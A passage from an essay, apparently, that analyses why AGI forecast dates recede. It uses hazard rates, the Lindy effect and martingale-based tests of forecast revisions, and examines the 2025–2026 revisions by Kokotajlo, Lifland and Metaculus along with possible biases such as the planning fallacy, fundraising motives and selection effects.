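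A uniform forecast spreads the probability evenly over a fixed period. Each year that passes without human-level AI leaves the remaining probability spread over fewer years, so the hazard rate rises and the forecast date moves later by less than a year. In the table, the wait falls from four years to three. Anyone who believes in a firm deadline should therefore move the date later after each such year but expect a shorter wait.

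### Falling hazard rates and the Lindy effect

If the hazard rate falls over time, the median date recedes by more than a year for each year that passes without arrival. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of no arrival by time *t* is (*t*₀/*t*)^α, with *t* counted from some starting point and *t*₀ the earliest possible arrival. Its hazard rate is α/*t*, which halves each time the elapsed time doubles. If nothing has arrived by time *t*, the median arrival time is *m* = 2^(1/α) × *t*. When α is 1, the median is twice the elapsed time, so the median remaining wait equals the wait so far.

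This is a version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. Cook's *The Lindy effect* (2012) compares how the hazard rate, the chance that something will end soon given that it has lasted so far, changes with age. The rate rises for people, stays constant for radioactive atoms, and falls for technologies, so a technology that has been in use for a long time will probably stay in use for a long time yet. Applied to AGI, the effect implies that the longer the world has gone without it, the longer we should expect to wait.

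A forecaster's hazard rate for AGI, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, can fall even while researchers are working hard on it, because the rate reflects the forecaster's beliefs as well as the technology. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that a person who is unsure of a constant hazard rate will behave as if it were falling. Each year without AGI is evidence against the higher rates, so the person's average estimate falls even though the true rate has not changed. Under Ord's assumptions, the same can happen when the true rate is rising, if it rises no faster than a power of time. The effect eventually fades if the forecaster is certain that the rate is above some minimum.

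This effect can be large. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI is easy, with a hazard rate of 0.3 a year, and a 50% chance that it is hard, with a rate of 0.03. The median date for AGI is then January 2032. After a year without AGI, the chance that it is easy falls only to 43%, but the median moves to June 2034, nearly two and a half years later.

Some forecasters have applied this reasoning to AGI itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a method that starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failures, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next try. If each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name, counts as one try, there had been 70 failures by January 2026, so the chance for 2026 was 1 in 72. Tom Davidson's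 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy extends the idea by also counting researchers' working years and computing power as tries. It also gives less weight to any distribution under which the absence of AGI so far was unlikely. Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other reasonable assumptions.

A pure Lindy forecast is weak because it uses only the length of the wait. Counting from 1956 gives a median of 2096, while counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, gives 2035. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a similar rule, which in 1993 gave the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, a one in twenty chance of publishing for more than 2,337 further years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises Gott's rule on the grounds that forecasters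 usually know something about the relevant time scales and should include it in their starting assumptions. AI forecasters know a good deal about computing power, spending and test results, so few of them should let their dates recede at the full Lindy rate.

### Why this is not a bias

Even if a forecast date is bound to move later while the milestone has not arrived, the forecaster need not have given a later date to begin with, because the original forecast also had to account for the cases in which the milestone arrives.

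With a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the mean arrival date seen from January 2026 is January 2036. The milestone has a 90.5% chance of not arriving during 2026, which would move the mean one year later. It has a 9.5% chance of arriving that year, on average in late June, about nine and a half years before the original mean. Multiplying each shift by its probability gives 0.905 years later and 0.905 years earlier. These cancel, so the forecaster has no reason to start from a different mean.

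Changes in the median do not average out in the same way. In the same example, the median moves from December 2032 to December 2033 if the milestone does not arrive in 2026, and about 6.4 years earlier if it does. On average it moves about three and a half months later over the year, although the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Changes in the probability of arrival by a fixed date do average out to zero, whatever the shape of the forecast. The chance of arrival by December 2032 starts at 50%. It falls to 44.7% if the milestone does not arrive in 2026 and rises to 100% if it does. These outcomes have probabilities of 90.5% and 9.5%, so the average remains 50%. Probabilities for fixed dates are therefore a better basis than medians for testing whether anyone could have predicted a revision.

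People still waiting for a milestone see only the forecasts that receded, not those that ended because it arrived. Imagine a thousand copies of the world, all with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year. After five years, the milestone has arrived in about 393 of them, and nobody there forecasts it any more. In the other 607, every forecaster's date has receded by five years. Critics there can correctly say that the date has receded every time, but they could not have observed anything else, because forecasts continue only in worlds where the milestone hasn't arrived.

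Ord (2026) notes in *Broad Timelines* that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". If the year is a median, the forecaster saw a 50% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by then.

This selection effect justifies only a limited amount of receding. If the median wait is seven years, the chance of seven years passing without human-level AI is one in two. The chance is one in eight for 21 years and about one in 32 for 35 years. A forecaster who is still saying "seven years away" by then has probably had the wrong hazard rate all along, and one who had allowed for that possibility would have started giving longer estimates much sooner.

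### The yardstick applied to 2025

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both moved later during 2025, and so did the combined forecast on Metaculus. The AI Futures Project treats a year given alone as the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's "2027" means mid-2027. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that the Metaculus forecast was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. That is a shift of 28 months, which Wiblin rounds to two and a half years.

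With a constant hazard rate, waiting alone would account for about one year of each movement. The last two columns below show the hazard rates that would account for all of it, assuming one rate up to the original median and a lower one after it. These rates are calculated from the forecasters' dates using the formula above, and the forecasters did not publish them.

| Forecast | Start of 2025 | January 2026 | Movement | Hazard rate before the first median | Rate needed after it |
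|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.4 years | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Lifland | mid-2032 | January 2035 | 2.5 years | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Metaculus | July 2031 | November 2033 | 2.3 years | 0.11 | 0.05 |

So the passage of time alone can explain the revisions only if Lifland and the Metaculus forecasters already expected the hazard rate to fall by more than half, and Kokotajlo already expected it to fall by more than two thirds.

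This is fairly plausible for Metaculus. Its February 2025 forecast, when the median briefly stood at April 2030, implies an average hazard rate of about 0.17 a year for the first 20 months and only about 0.09 a year for the eight years after the median. If the early probability was spread evenly, a year without human-level AI should have moved the median nearly two years later. If the site's users thought arrival within the first few months very unlikely, and gave the whole first year only 8%, the median should have moved about one year later. By February 2026 the median was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The passage of time probably explains between a third and two thirds of that roughly three-year delay.

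Lifland's forecasts also have roughly the shape needed for waiting to push the date back substantially. The December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder implies an average hazard rate of 0.12 in the five years before the median and only 0.03 in the decades after it. Waiting could therefore have produced much of the movement in the AGI date, but the reasons Lifland gave at the time were mostly about the model. The formula gives the delay that waiting would have justified, but it can't identify the forecaster's actual reasons.

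Kokotajlo's revision is much harder to explain this way. He would have had to think that AGI was very likely to come by mid-2027 but that, if it hadn't come by then, it was rather unlikely to come for several years. His forecast from early 2026 is almost the opposite, with the highest hazard rate between 2029 and 2033. Even if he meant the very end of 2027, his date still moved three years, so at least half of the move was probably a real change of mind.

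The comparison is easier when a forecaster gives probabilities for fixed dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that at the start of 2025 Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, the figures were about 15% and 45%. Waiting alone would explain the drop from 25% to 15% only if Greenblatt had put nearly 12% on the first eight months, almost half of the chance for the whole four years. Greenblatt instead attributed the change to progress that had been only somewhat faster than its historical rate, when it had seemed quite possible that AI would by then be completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time.

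By this yardstick, even an unchanged date can reflect new evidence. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in December 2022 and still 2027 in January 2025. With a constant hazard rate, two years without human-level AI should have moved it to 2029, so either news of progress had offset the delay or he had not revisited the number. Similarly, the shift in spring 2026 towards earlier dates reflected slightly more than a year and a half of good news, because three months of waiting would otherwise have moved the date later.

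### Soon or much later

Many people who expect AGI early also think it could take a long time if it does not come early. Wiblin describes 2028 to 2032 as possibly a make-or-break period, because the money, chips and electricity going into AI cannot keep growing so fast for much longer, and he expects slower progress afterwards. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise*, one participant says that if 2050 passes without AGI, someone who had thought it likely by then should conclude that AGI is impossible, that it needs far more advanced technology, or that civilisation has partly collapsed.

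The median of a forecast of this shape should jump when the early window closes. The psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) set a problem that shows how in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. A tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one will come before midnight, and it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. As the tourist waits, the chance that a bus will come before midnight falls from 60% to 43% at 11:45 and 20% at 11:55, but the chance that it will come in the next five minutes rises from 10% to 14% and then 20%.

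The tourist's median arrival time for the bus starts at 11:55 and has slipped to midnight by 11:40. A moment later, the chance of any bus that night drops below half and the median jumps to the following morning, though nothing happened at 11:40 to cause the jump. If the tourist gave a single time as the forecast, it would change by several hours within a minute, even as the chance of a bus in the next five minutes reached its highest level of the evening.

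Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 contains a milder version of this jump. Ord divides the forecast's probability by US presidential term, and the hazard rates follow from the probabilities for each term.

| Period | Probability of arrival | Chance of no arrival before it | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 0.11 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 0.17 |
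| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 0.11 |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 24% | below 0.07 until the 90% date |

The last rate is a maximum because Kokotajlo's 90% date is some time after 2050. If AGI has not arrived by January 2029, three years of waiting alone would move his median back a little over two years, from December 2030 to early 2033. If it still has not arrived by January 2033, those four further years would move his median back at least seven more, to about 2040 or later. The median would recede by less than a year per year while the most likely years were still ahead, and much faster once they had passed.

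His dates have since moved earlier, so these numbers no longer describe what he expects. But any forecaster who publishes a full distribution also implies what dates they will give later if human-level AI still hasn't arrived. A reader can calculate those dates in advance and compare them with what the forecaster says then.

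## Testing whether the revisions could have been predicted

Waiting explains only part of the delay in 2025, and none of the shift to earlier dates in 2026. The rest should be a response to news. If it is, nobody could have predicted which way the forecast would move on average, because a forecaster who expects a revision has a reason to make it immediately.

### The average revision should be zero

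Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance that next year's models will do a week's work unaided. If they do, the forecaster expects to raise the 2030 forecast to 50%, and if they don't, to lower it to 20%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%, so the forecaster should already be saying 38%. Next year the forecaster will then either raise the forecast by 12 points or lower it by 18, and the expected change is zero.

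Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. If *p*ₜ is the forecast at time *t*, then

*p*ₜ = E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything the forecaster knows at time *t*]

where E stands for the average over what might happen next. Another name for the rule is conservation of expected evidence.

Under the rule, the direction of a revision can still be predictable. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about the dangers of AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. That person will almost certainly become surer, but only by one point, and there is a 1% chance of a 99-point fall. Carlsmith also borrows an example from Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall,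 a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passengers should expect to see no sign, but its absence would raise the risk only to 10%. Similarly, a forecaster who allows for a possible slowdown of AI can expect the chance of human-level AI by 2030 to rise gradually while no slowdown comes.

Large upward revisions should also be unlikely. The chance that a probability will ever grow to *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*. Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 50%.

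Carlsmith had broken the rule himself in an earlier report, which gave a 65% chance of advanced, agent-like AI by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe from it. Those figures implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once such AI existed. He realised that when facing it he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and concluded that 5% had been too low from the start.

### Why the median breaks the rule

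If the arrival of human-level AI by the end of 2030 counts as 1 and non-arrival as 0, the forecast chance of arrival is the average score the forecaster expects. News can raise or lower that chance, but the possible new values, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the original chance. This is not generally true of median arrival dates.

A forecaster might give human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, and know they will learn which next month. Their median today is 2030. Next month it will either stay there or jump to 2050, so it can only move later, by eight years on average. Naming 2038 now wouldn't correct for this, because 2038 isn't their median. Their probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is 60% today and has a 60% chance of becoming 100% and a 40% chance of becoming 0%, so on average it won't change.

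Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove the general result in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*. If a forecaster's successive distributions are calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply, then the probability of any fixed event is a martingale, and so is the mean date. But a published series of mean dates is hard to test, because any series, however wild, is likely under some set of beliefs, as Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. A mean that swings by five years every few months would be odd from someone certain that AI will arrive this decade, but ordinary from someone who takes dates centuries away seriously. Swings in the probability of a fixed event are easier to judge because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

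### Nordhaus's test: does one revision predict the next?

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus studied repeated forecasts of one fixed event, such as the oil price in a particular year. If each forecast uses all the information in the earlier ones, a revision should be uncorrelated with the revisions before it. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 showed positive correlation, meaning that an upward revision tended to be followed by another.

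If four successive forecasts of the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 are 0.50, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70, the revisions are −0.15, +0.10 and +0.25. Multiplying each revision by the next gives −0.015 and +0.025. Over many forecasts, these products should average zero. A positive average means revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative average means they tend to reverse.

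Reluctance to change one's mind is enough to produce a positive average. Wilkinson and Ferro describe a forecaster who always moves halfway from the last published forecast to their current best estimate. If news arrives that should raise the chance by 20 points, this forecaster adds 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. A reader who noticed this habit could double the first revision and get the full 20-point change immediately.

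Four forecasts give only two products, far too few to show whether the revisions were predictable. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling the revisions for several events when each has only a few. Pooling an AI forecaster's chances of arrival by 2028, 2030 and 2035 would add little, because the same news moves all three. Adding questions on unrelated subjects would help more. A fuller test, also from Wilkinson and Ferro, is possible when forecasters publish whole distributions. The tester draws an arrival year at random from the new forecast and notes its percentile in the old one. If the forecasts are calibrated, percentiles collected over many revisions will spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one to the next.

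*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* applied Nordhaus's approach to a crowd, comparing each day's change in forecast with the next day's on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A rise was slightly more likely to be followed by a fall, probably because forecasts with few contributors are noisy. On the busiest questions, changes had a slight tendency to continue in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, but this disappeared within two days. The analysis did not examine AI questions separately, and daily changes can't show whether a crowd takes years to absorb news about a distant event.

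The Metaculus forecast for AGI looks like such a case. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), its median went from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten years away by 2025. But medians exaggerate this kind of change. If the hazard rate is constant, these medians imply that the chance of AGI by 2035 rose from about 19% to a little over 50%. By Carlsmith's limit, even a faultless crowd's forecast could rise that much nearly four times in ten.

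### Augenblick and Rabin's test: movement against uncertainty

A forecaster who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting surer of the answer. Augenblick and Rabin turn this into a test with two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the forecast is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain either way. For any forecaster who updates correctly, whatever the news,

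expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from *p* to *q*,

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, the forecaster knows 2*p* − 1 before the news comes, and *p* − *q* averages zero because the forecast is a martingale. So the expression averages zero.

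Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the chance that both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

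Here is the test on the four AI forecasts above.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.0100 | −0.0200 | 0.0300 |
| 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.0250 |
| Total | 0.095 | 0.04 | 0.055 |

The forecast moved more than twice as much as the gain in certainty would justify. All of the excess comes from the second and third revisions, when the forecast moved back towards 50% and then past it.

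The first revision adds nothing because 2*p* − 1 is zero when *p* is 50%, so the test can never detect a problem with a revision that starts there. This makes it awkward to use on AI dates, since a forecaster always gives 50% to arrival by their median year. Anyone using the test should also track the probability of arrival by years well before and after the median.

### What a failure suggests

Long runs of revisions in one direction suggest under-reaction, as with the forecaster who moves only halfway. Frequent reversals with too much movement suggest over-reaction, either to news or to the current mood. Augenblick and Rabin also distinguish two kinds of error: people who give too little weight to what they already knew revise too much and end up unsure, while people who cling to a first impression revise too little and end up too sure.

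More than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 tended to overreact. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters are like this, they will change their forecasts a little too much after every model release and take too long to adjust to a very important result.

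The size of the excess can be misleading unless we also look at the direction of the revisions. Suppose a forecaster's probability of arrival by 2030 rises from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.30 and then 0.40. Movement is 0.03 and uncertainty rises by 0.15, so the excess is 0.18. Because every revision went the same way, a starting figure that was too low, or slow absorption of the evidence, explains the excess better than jumpiness does.

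### How little one path can show

A perfect forecaster can appear to under-react on a single question. A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proposed rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasting whether a zero will come up. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero appears, it falls every day, to 61%, 57%, 52% and eventually 0%. All ten revisions go the same way, and total movement is about 0.05 against a fall in uncertainty of 0.23. Both tests point to under-reaction, although every forecast was exactly right. These cases are balanced by the other 65%, in which a zero does appear and the forecast jumps to 100%.

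Runs are also common when all the news concerns one large unknown, such as whether AI can take over AI research. In a simple example from Augenblick and Rabin, a forecaster starts at 50% and receives signals that are each right three times in four. One favourable signal raises the forecast to 75%. The second signal has a five in eight chance of also being favourable, which would raise the forecast to 90%. Otherwise the forecast returns to 50%. The second revision is therefore more likely to repeat the direction of the first than to reverse it, but it still averages zero because the less likely fall is 25 points and the more likely rise is only 15. Someone who counts only the directions of revisions, not their sizes, will therefore find runs even in a faultless forecaster's record.

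Augenblick and Rabin worked out how extreme a single path must be before it counts as strong evidence. A correctly updated forecast that starts at 50% has an average movement of 0.25. Its movement can exceed 5 at most one time in twenty, because otherwise the average would be higher, so a total above 5 is grounds for rejecting correct updating at the usual 95% standard. Tighter proofs lower the threshold to about 2.07, and numerical work suggests it is near 1.31. The example's total of 0.095 is far below all three. For tests that combine many forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take more than 30 series like the example.

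There is no such threshold for too little movement. A forecaster can approach the right answer in tiny steps, as with the die, and a single path of forecasts can never rule that out. This is a problem because critics of receding dates complain about slow movement in one direction.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland under the two tests

Both published series have later dates in 2025, with earlier dates before and after. They consist of medians, which must be converted to probabilities before either test can be applied. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 implied by each median, assuming a constant hazard rate. The forecasters did not publish these probabilities.

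| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 81% | 43% |
| April 2025 | 71% | 47% |
| July to August 2025 | 57% | 38% |
| November 2025 | 54% | 31% |
| January 2026 | 50% | 32% |
| April 2026 | 64% | 36% |
| November 2026 | 79–98% | 79–98% |

Converting a median into a probability by assuming a constant hazard rate is crude. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland in July 2022 gave about a 20% chance by 2036 and a median of 2050. With a constant hazard rate, that median would imply nearly 30% by 2036.

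If the value for November 2026 is 92%, which corresponds to an even chance before 2028, Kokotajlo's movement is 0.13 and his uncertainty falls by 0.08. For Lifland the figures are 0.33 and 0.17. Both series moved too much, but the threshold for a single path is above 2 for both under Augenblick and Rabin's general formula. About 95% of Lifland's movement comes from the November revision. Up to April 2026, his movement and fall in uncertainty were almost equal, at 0.016 and 0.015.

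Nordhaus's test suggests under-reaction instead. Four of Kokotajlo's five products are positive, as are three of Lifland's five, and the largest in each series comes from the two upward revisions of 2026. Before those, Kokotajlo's probability fell four times in a row. Even if each revision were independent and equally likely to go up or down, four in a row would go the same way one time in eight, and time passing without human-level AI makes a fall more likely than a rise. Pooling the two forecasters would not help much, because their series are not independent.

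Gaps in the record are another problem. People tend to announce a forecast when it has changed, so a rise and fall between two announcements goes unrecorded, and several small changes can look like one big one. The tests work best on forecasts made on a schedule fixed in advance. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update every quarter, and it published an update in August even though its dates had hardly changed. A few years of such updates would be much better evidence than the scattered remarks that make up the older record.

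### Should they have moved months earlier?

After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi told forecasters, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." This is an informal version of the martingale argument. Given what the companies were already reporting, forecasters should have expected METR to find an acceleration. If they knew that finding would move their dates earlier, they had no reason to wait for it. Anthropic's document on its Haiku model had already put the new pace of progress at about 1.7 times the old, close to METR's 1.9. Zvi reports making only minor changes after METR's report, having already made the major ones.

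The AI Futures Project's August update contains a possible example of a revision that was due but had not yet been made. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, wrote that some of the model's inputs dated from the previous December, that progress in 2026 might run above the trend, and that spending on AI now looked likely to be higher than those inputs assumed. These points favored an earlier date. But Halstead also thought the model was too confident and expected unknown problems to cause delay, and so lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. A good reason to expect an earlier date does not make the overall revision predictable if there are also reasons to expect a later one.

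Lifland and colleagues defend the revision by saying that the acceleration in the report was "very unexpected". A big revision after such a surprise is consistent with Carlsmith's limit. Suppose that in August Lifland had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 at 20%. The limit would have allowed up to a 40% chance that this estimate would one day reach 50%, and the speed-up that raised it to 50% had a chance of under 4% in the August model. So the November revision does not show that the forecasters handled the report badly. If they made a mistake, it was thinking in August that such a report was so improbable.

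Whether that was a mistake depends on how much to trust what AI companies say about themselves. Companies have reasons to exaggerate, so METR's confirmation, even in a redacted report, adds evidence that their own statements could not. Naam thinks the forecasts should have moved later instead. It is hard to say that the direction of the overdue revision was obvious when informed critics still disagree about it.

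Zvi's charge would be easier to judge if forecasters had written down beforehand what they expected METR to find and what date they would give after each possible result. If they averaged the chance of human-level AI by a fixed year across those results, weighting each result by how likely they thought it was, the answer should match the forecast they were publishing at the time. They could write down these predictions before the next such report.

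Until then, a forecaster who suspects that a revision is overdue should make the whole revision at once. Carlsmith warns against staying close to an old number to be consistent, and recommends saying "oops" instead. A forecaster who moves only part of the way, to avoid seeming erratic, creates a run of revisions in the same direction, which Nordhaus's test detects.

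## Checking for motive, selection and changed definitions

The statistical tests can show that a forecaster's revisions follow a pattern, but not why. A run of small steps towards later dates could come from caution, embarrassment, a wish to agree with colleagues, or bad luck. To tell these apart, a reader has to work out how each would affect a series of dates and then look for those effects in the record.

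A bias towards early dates is also different from a habit of postponing them. If a forecaster always names a date three years too early but responds properly to news, readers who know this can add three years and use the forecast. No fixed correction works for a forecaster who starts with a fair date and postpones it whenever it comes close, because they will postpone the next date too.

### The planning fallacy

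Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students' best guess was 34 days and their worst-case guess was 49. They took about 55 days, and only about 30% finished by their own best guess. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned earlier projects. In another experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the current task.

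The students guessed about 61% of the true time. Someone who makes the same error about a milestone ten years away will say it is 6.1 years away. Five years later they will say 3.05 years, which puts the date almost two years later than before. With this error, the date recedes by nearly five months a year while the stated wait keeps shrinking, so a wait that never shrinks must have another cause.

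The same researchers found that people who predicted when others would finish guessed too late. An engineer at OpenAI who estimates when OpenAI's next system will be ready is therefore at risk of the planning fallacy, while Kokotajlo and Lifland, who forecast other people's work, should if anything lean late. Outsiders are only partly protected, because they draw on insiders' estimates. One reason Kokotajlo and Lifland gave earlier dates in April 2026 was that researchers at AI companies had stood by their own early dates. The size of the students' error is also a poor guide to the size of the error for AI, because a thesis has a known end and nobody has finished a human-level AI before.

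One check is to compare the dates that insiders and outsiders give for the same milestone. If insiders consistently give earlier dates, the planning fallacy could explain the difference, although insiders may also know more.

### Money, attention and alarm

Company leaders need to raise money, and a near date makes their product sound more valuable. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said some of his peers were far too certain, and that there might be "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things".

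People who want governments to act also have a reason to name near dates, and the same person can have both motives. Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he chose such provocative terms partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently. He was explaining his wording, not his date of about 2030, but someone who chooses words for their effect could also choose a date for that reason.

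In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, one participant suggested that the prediction that best serves a forecaster is a date close enough to be exciting and win a book deal, but far enough away that people will have forgotten it when it fails. A forecaster who followed this strategy would always predict the same wait, so the date would recede by a year every year. An honest forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't show that a forecaster is self-serving.

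Another participant warned that it is tempting to find a motive to explain any date. A reader can guard against this by writing down which date would suit the forecaster best before looking at the one they gave. For example, an early date would suit a chief executive whose company is raising money this year, so if they give a late one, that motive doesn't explain it.

Another check is to compare people who have more to gain from attention with people who have less. The notes to the same discussion compare public predictions with surveys of similar groups, and the surveys' dates were 0 to 23 years later. The comparison was quick, and it can't separate exaggeration from selection, because people who sincerely expect AI soon are more likely to write a book about it.

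### Saving face and fitting in

If forecasters revise their dates to avoid admitting a miss, the revisions should cluster shortly before the forecast date and move it just far enough to avoid an obvious failure. Kokotajlo gave up his 2027 date in February 2025, about two years ahead, which doesn't fit that pattern well. A forecaster who keeps a date until a few months before it arrives and then discovers a new obstacle fits it much better.

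Forecasters differ in how much a missed forecast harms them and in how much motive they have to hide it. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared AI forecasters with economists at banks, whose long-range forecasts hardly anyone tracks. Being wrong several times seldom hurts these economists' careers, because they can remind people of the forecasts that came true. A forecaster in that position has little need to revise an old date and can just stop mentioning it.

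If forecasters conform to their colleagues, their dates should cluster, and one revision should follow another even when there has been no news. Lifland's move to 2035 in mid-2024, after spending time among people with earlier dates, may be an example. One can test for this by listing everyone's revisions in chronological order and checking who moved first and whether those who followed gave their own reasons.

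The wish to seem respectable can also lead researchers to give later dates. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson pointed out that researchers remember the field's failed predictions and try hard to stay respectable, for instance by talking only about AI for narrow tasks. A researcher who privately expected human-level AI in ten years might therefore publicly say thirty.

### Who enters the record, and who leaves it

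People choose to work on human-level AI partly because they think it is possible soon. In the notes to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, AGI researchers' predictions looked like the more optimistic half of all AI researchers' predictions. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* estimates that this kind of selection could shift a group's median prediction by as much as a few decades, but probably not more. It adds that the AGI researchers might be right, since the people working closest to a promising idea may see its promise first.

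Selection makes a group's date too early. It does not by itself make any member postpone their own date, but the group's date can still recede. Suppose that people who expect AGI within ten years keep joining a field, and those who stop believing it leave. The field's forecast will always be "ten years", even if no individual has ever moved a date.

Some people do leave in this way. *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* was a LessWrong thread from about 2022 for forecasters who had moved their dates later. One participant had founded a startup in 2016 to build safe AGI before 2030, decided after two years of study that this was wrong, and closed it. By the time of the thread, this person thought AGI so distant that they could no longer give a sensible estimate. Closing the company is strong evidence of a sincere change of mind, but a table of current dates would omit this person because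 they have no date to enter. Anyone who compiles such a table should find out what became of the people in older versions.

Another participant in the thread tried to correct for drift in advance. In 2015 he expected AGI in 2025, and by the time of the thread his median was about 2030. If each revision were half the size of the last, he would say 2032.5 in 2029 and 2033.75 a few years later. His dates would converge on 2035, so a forecaster who believed in the pattern should say 2035 immediately. But his date had receded by only five years in about seven. With a constant hazard rate, it would have receded by about seven years simply because AGI had not arrived, so he had less drift to correct than he feared.

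### Sceptics have reputations too

A sceptic who has said for years that AI is overrated would lose face if human-level AI arrived, and has readers who subscribed to hear that it won't. Marcus says there will be no AGI this decade, and uses the definition Hassabis gave in January 2026, which includes physical skill. Under that definition, a machine that could do nearly all office work but could not play football would not count as AGI. Marcus has good reasons for preferring a strict definition, but it also lets a sceptic stay right for longer.

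Sceptics also have favourite methods. One participant in the LessWrong thread had hoped for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and had grown more doubtful about AGI as funding went to neural networks alone. That doubt could reflect sound judgement about which method works, or disappointment that others had ignored the participant's preferred one. As with an optimist, the test is whether the forecaster said in advance what result from the rival method would make them predict an earlier date.

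### When the milestone changes

A forecaster can keep using the term "AGI" while changing what it means. Requiring more of AGI makes the forecast date later, and substituting a weaker milestone makes it earlier, even if the technology is progressing as the forecaster expected.

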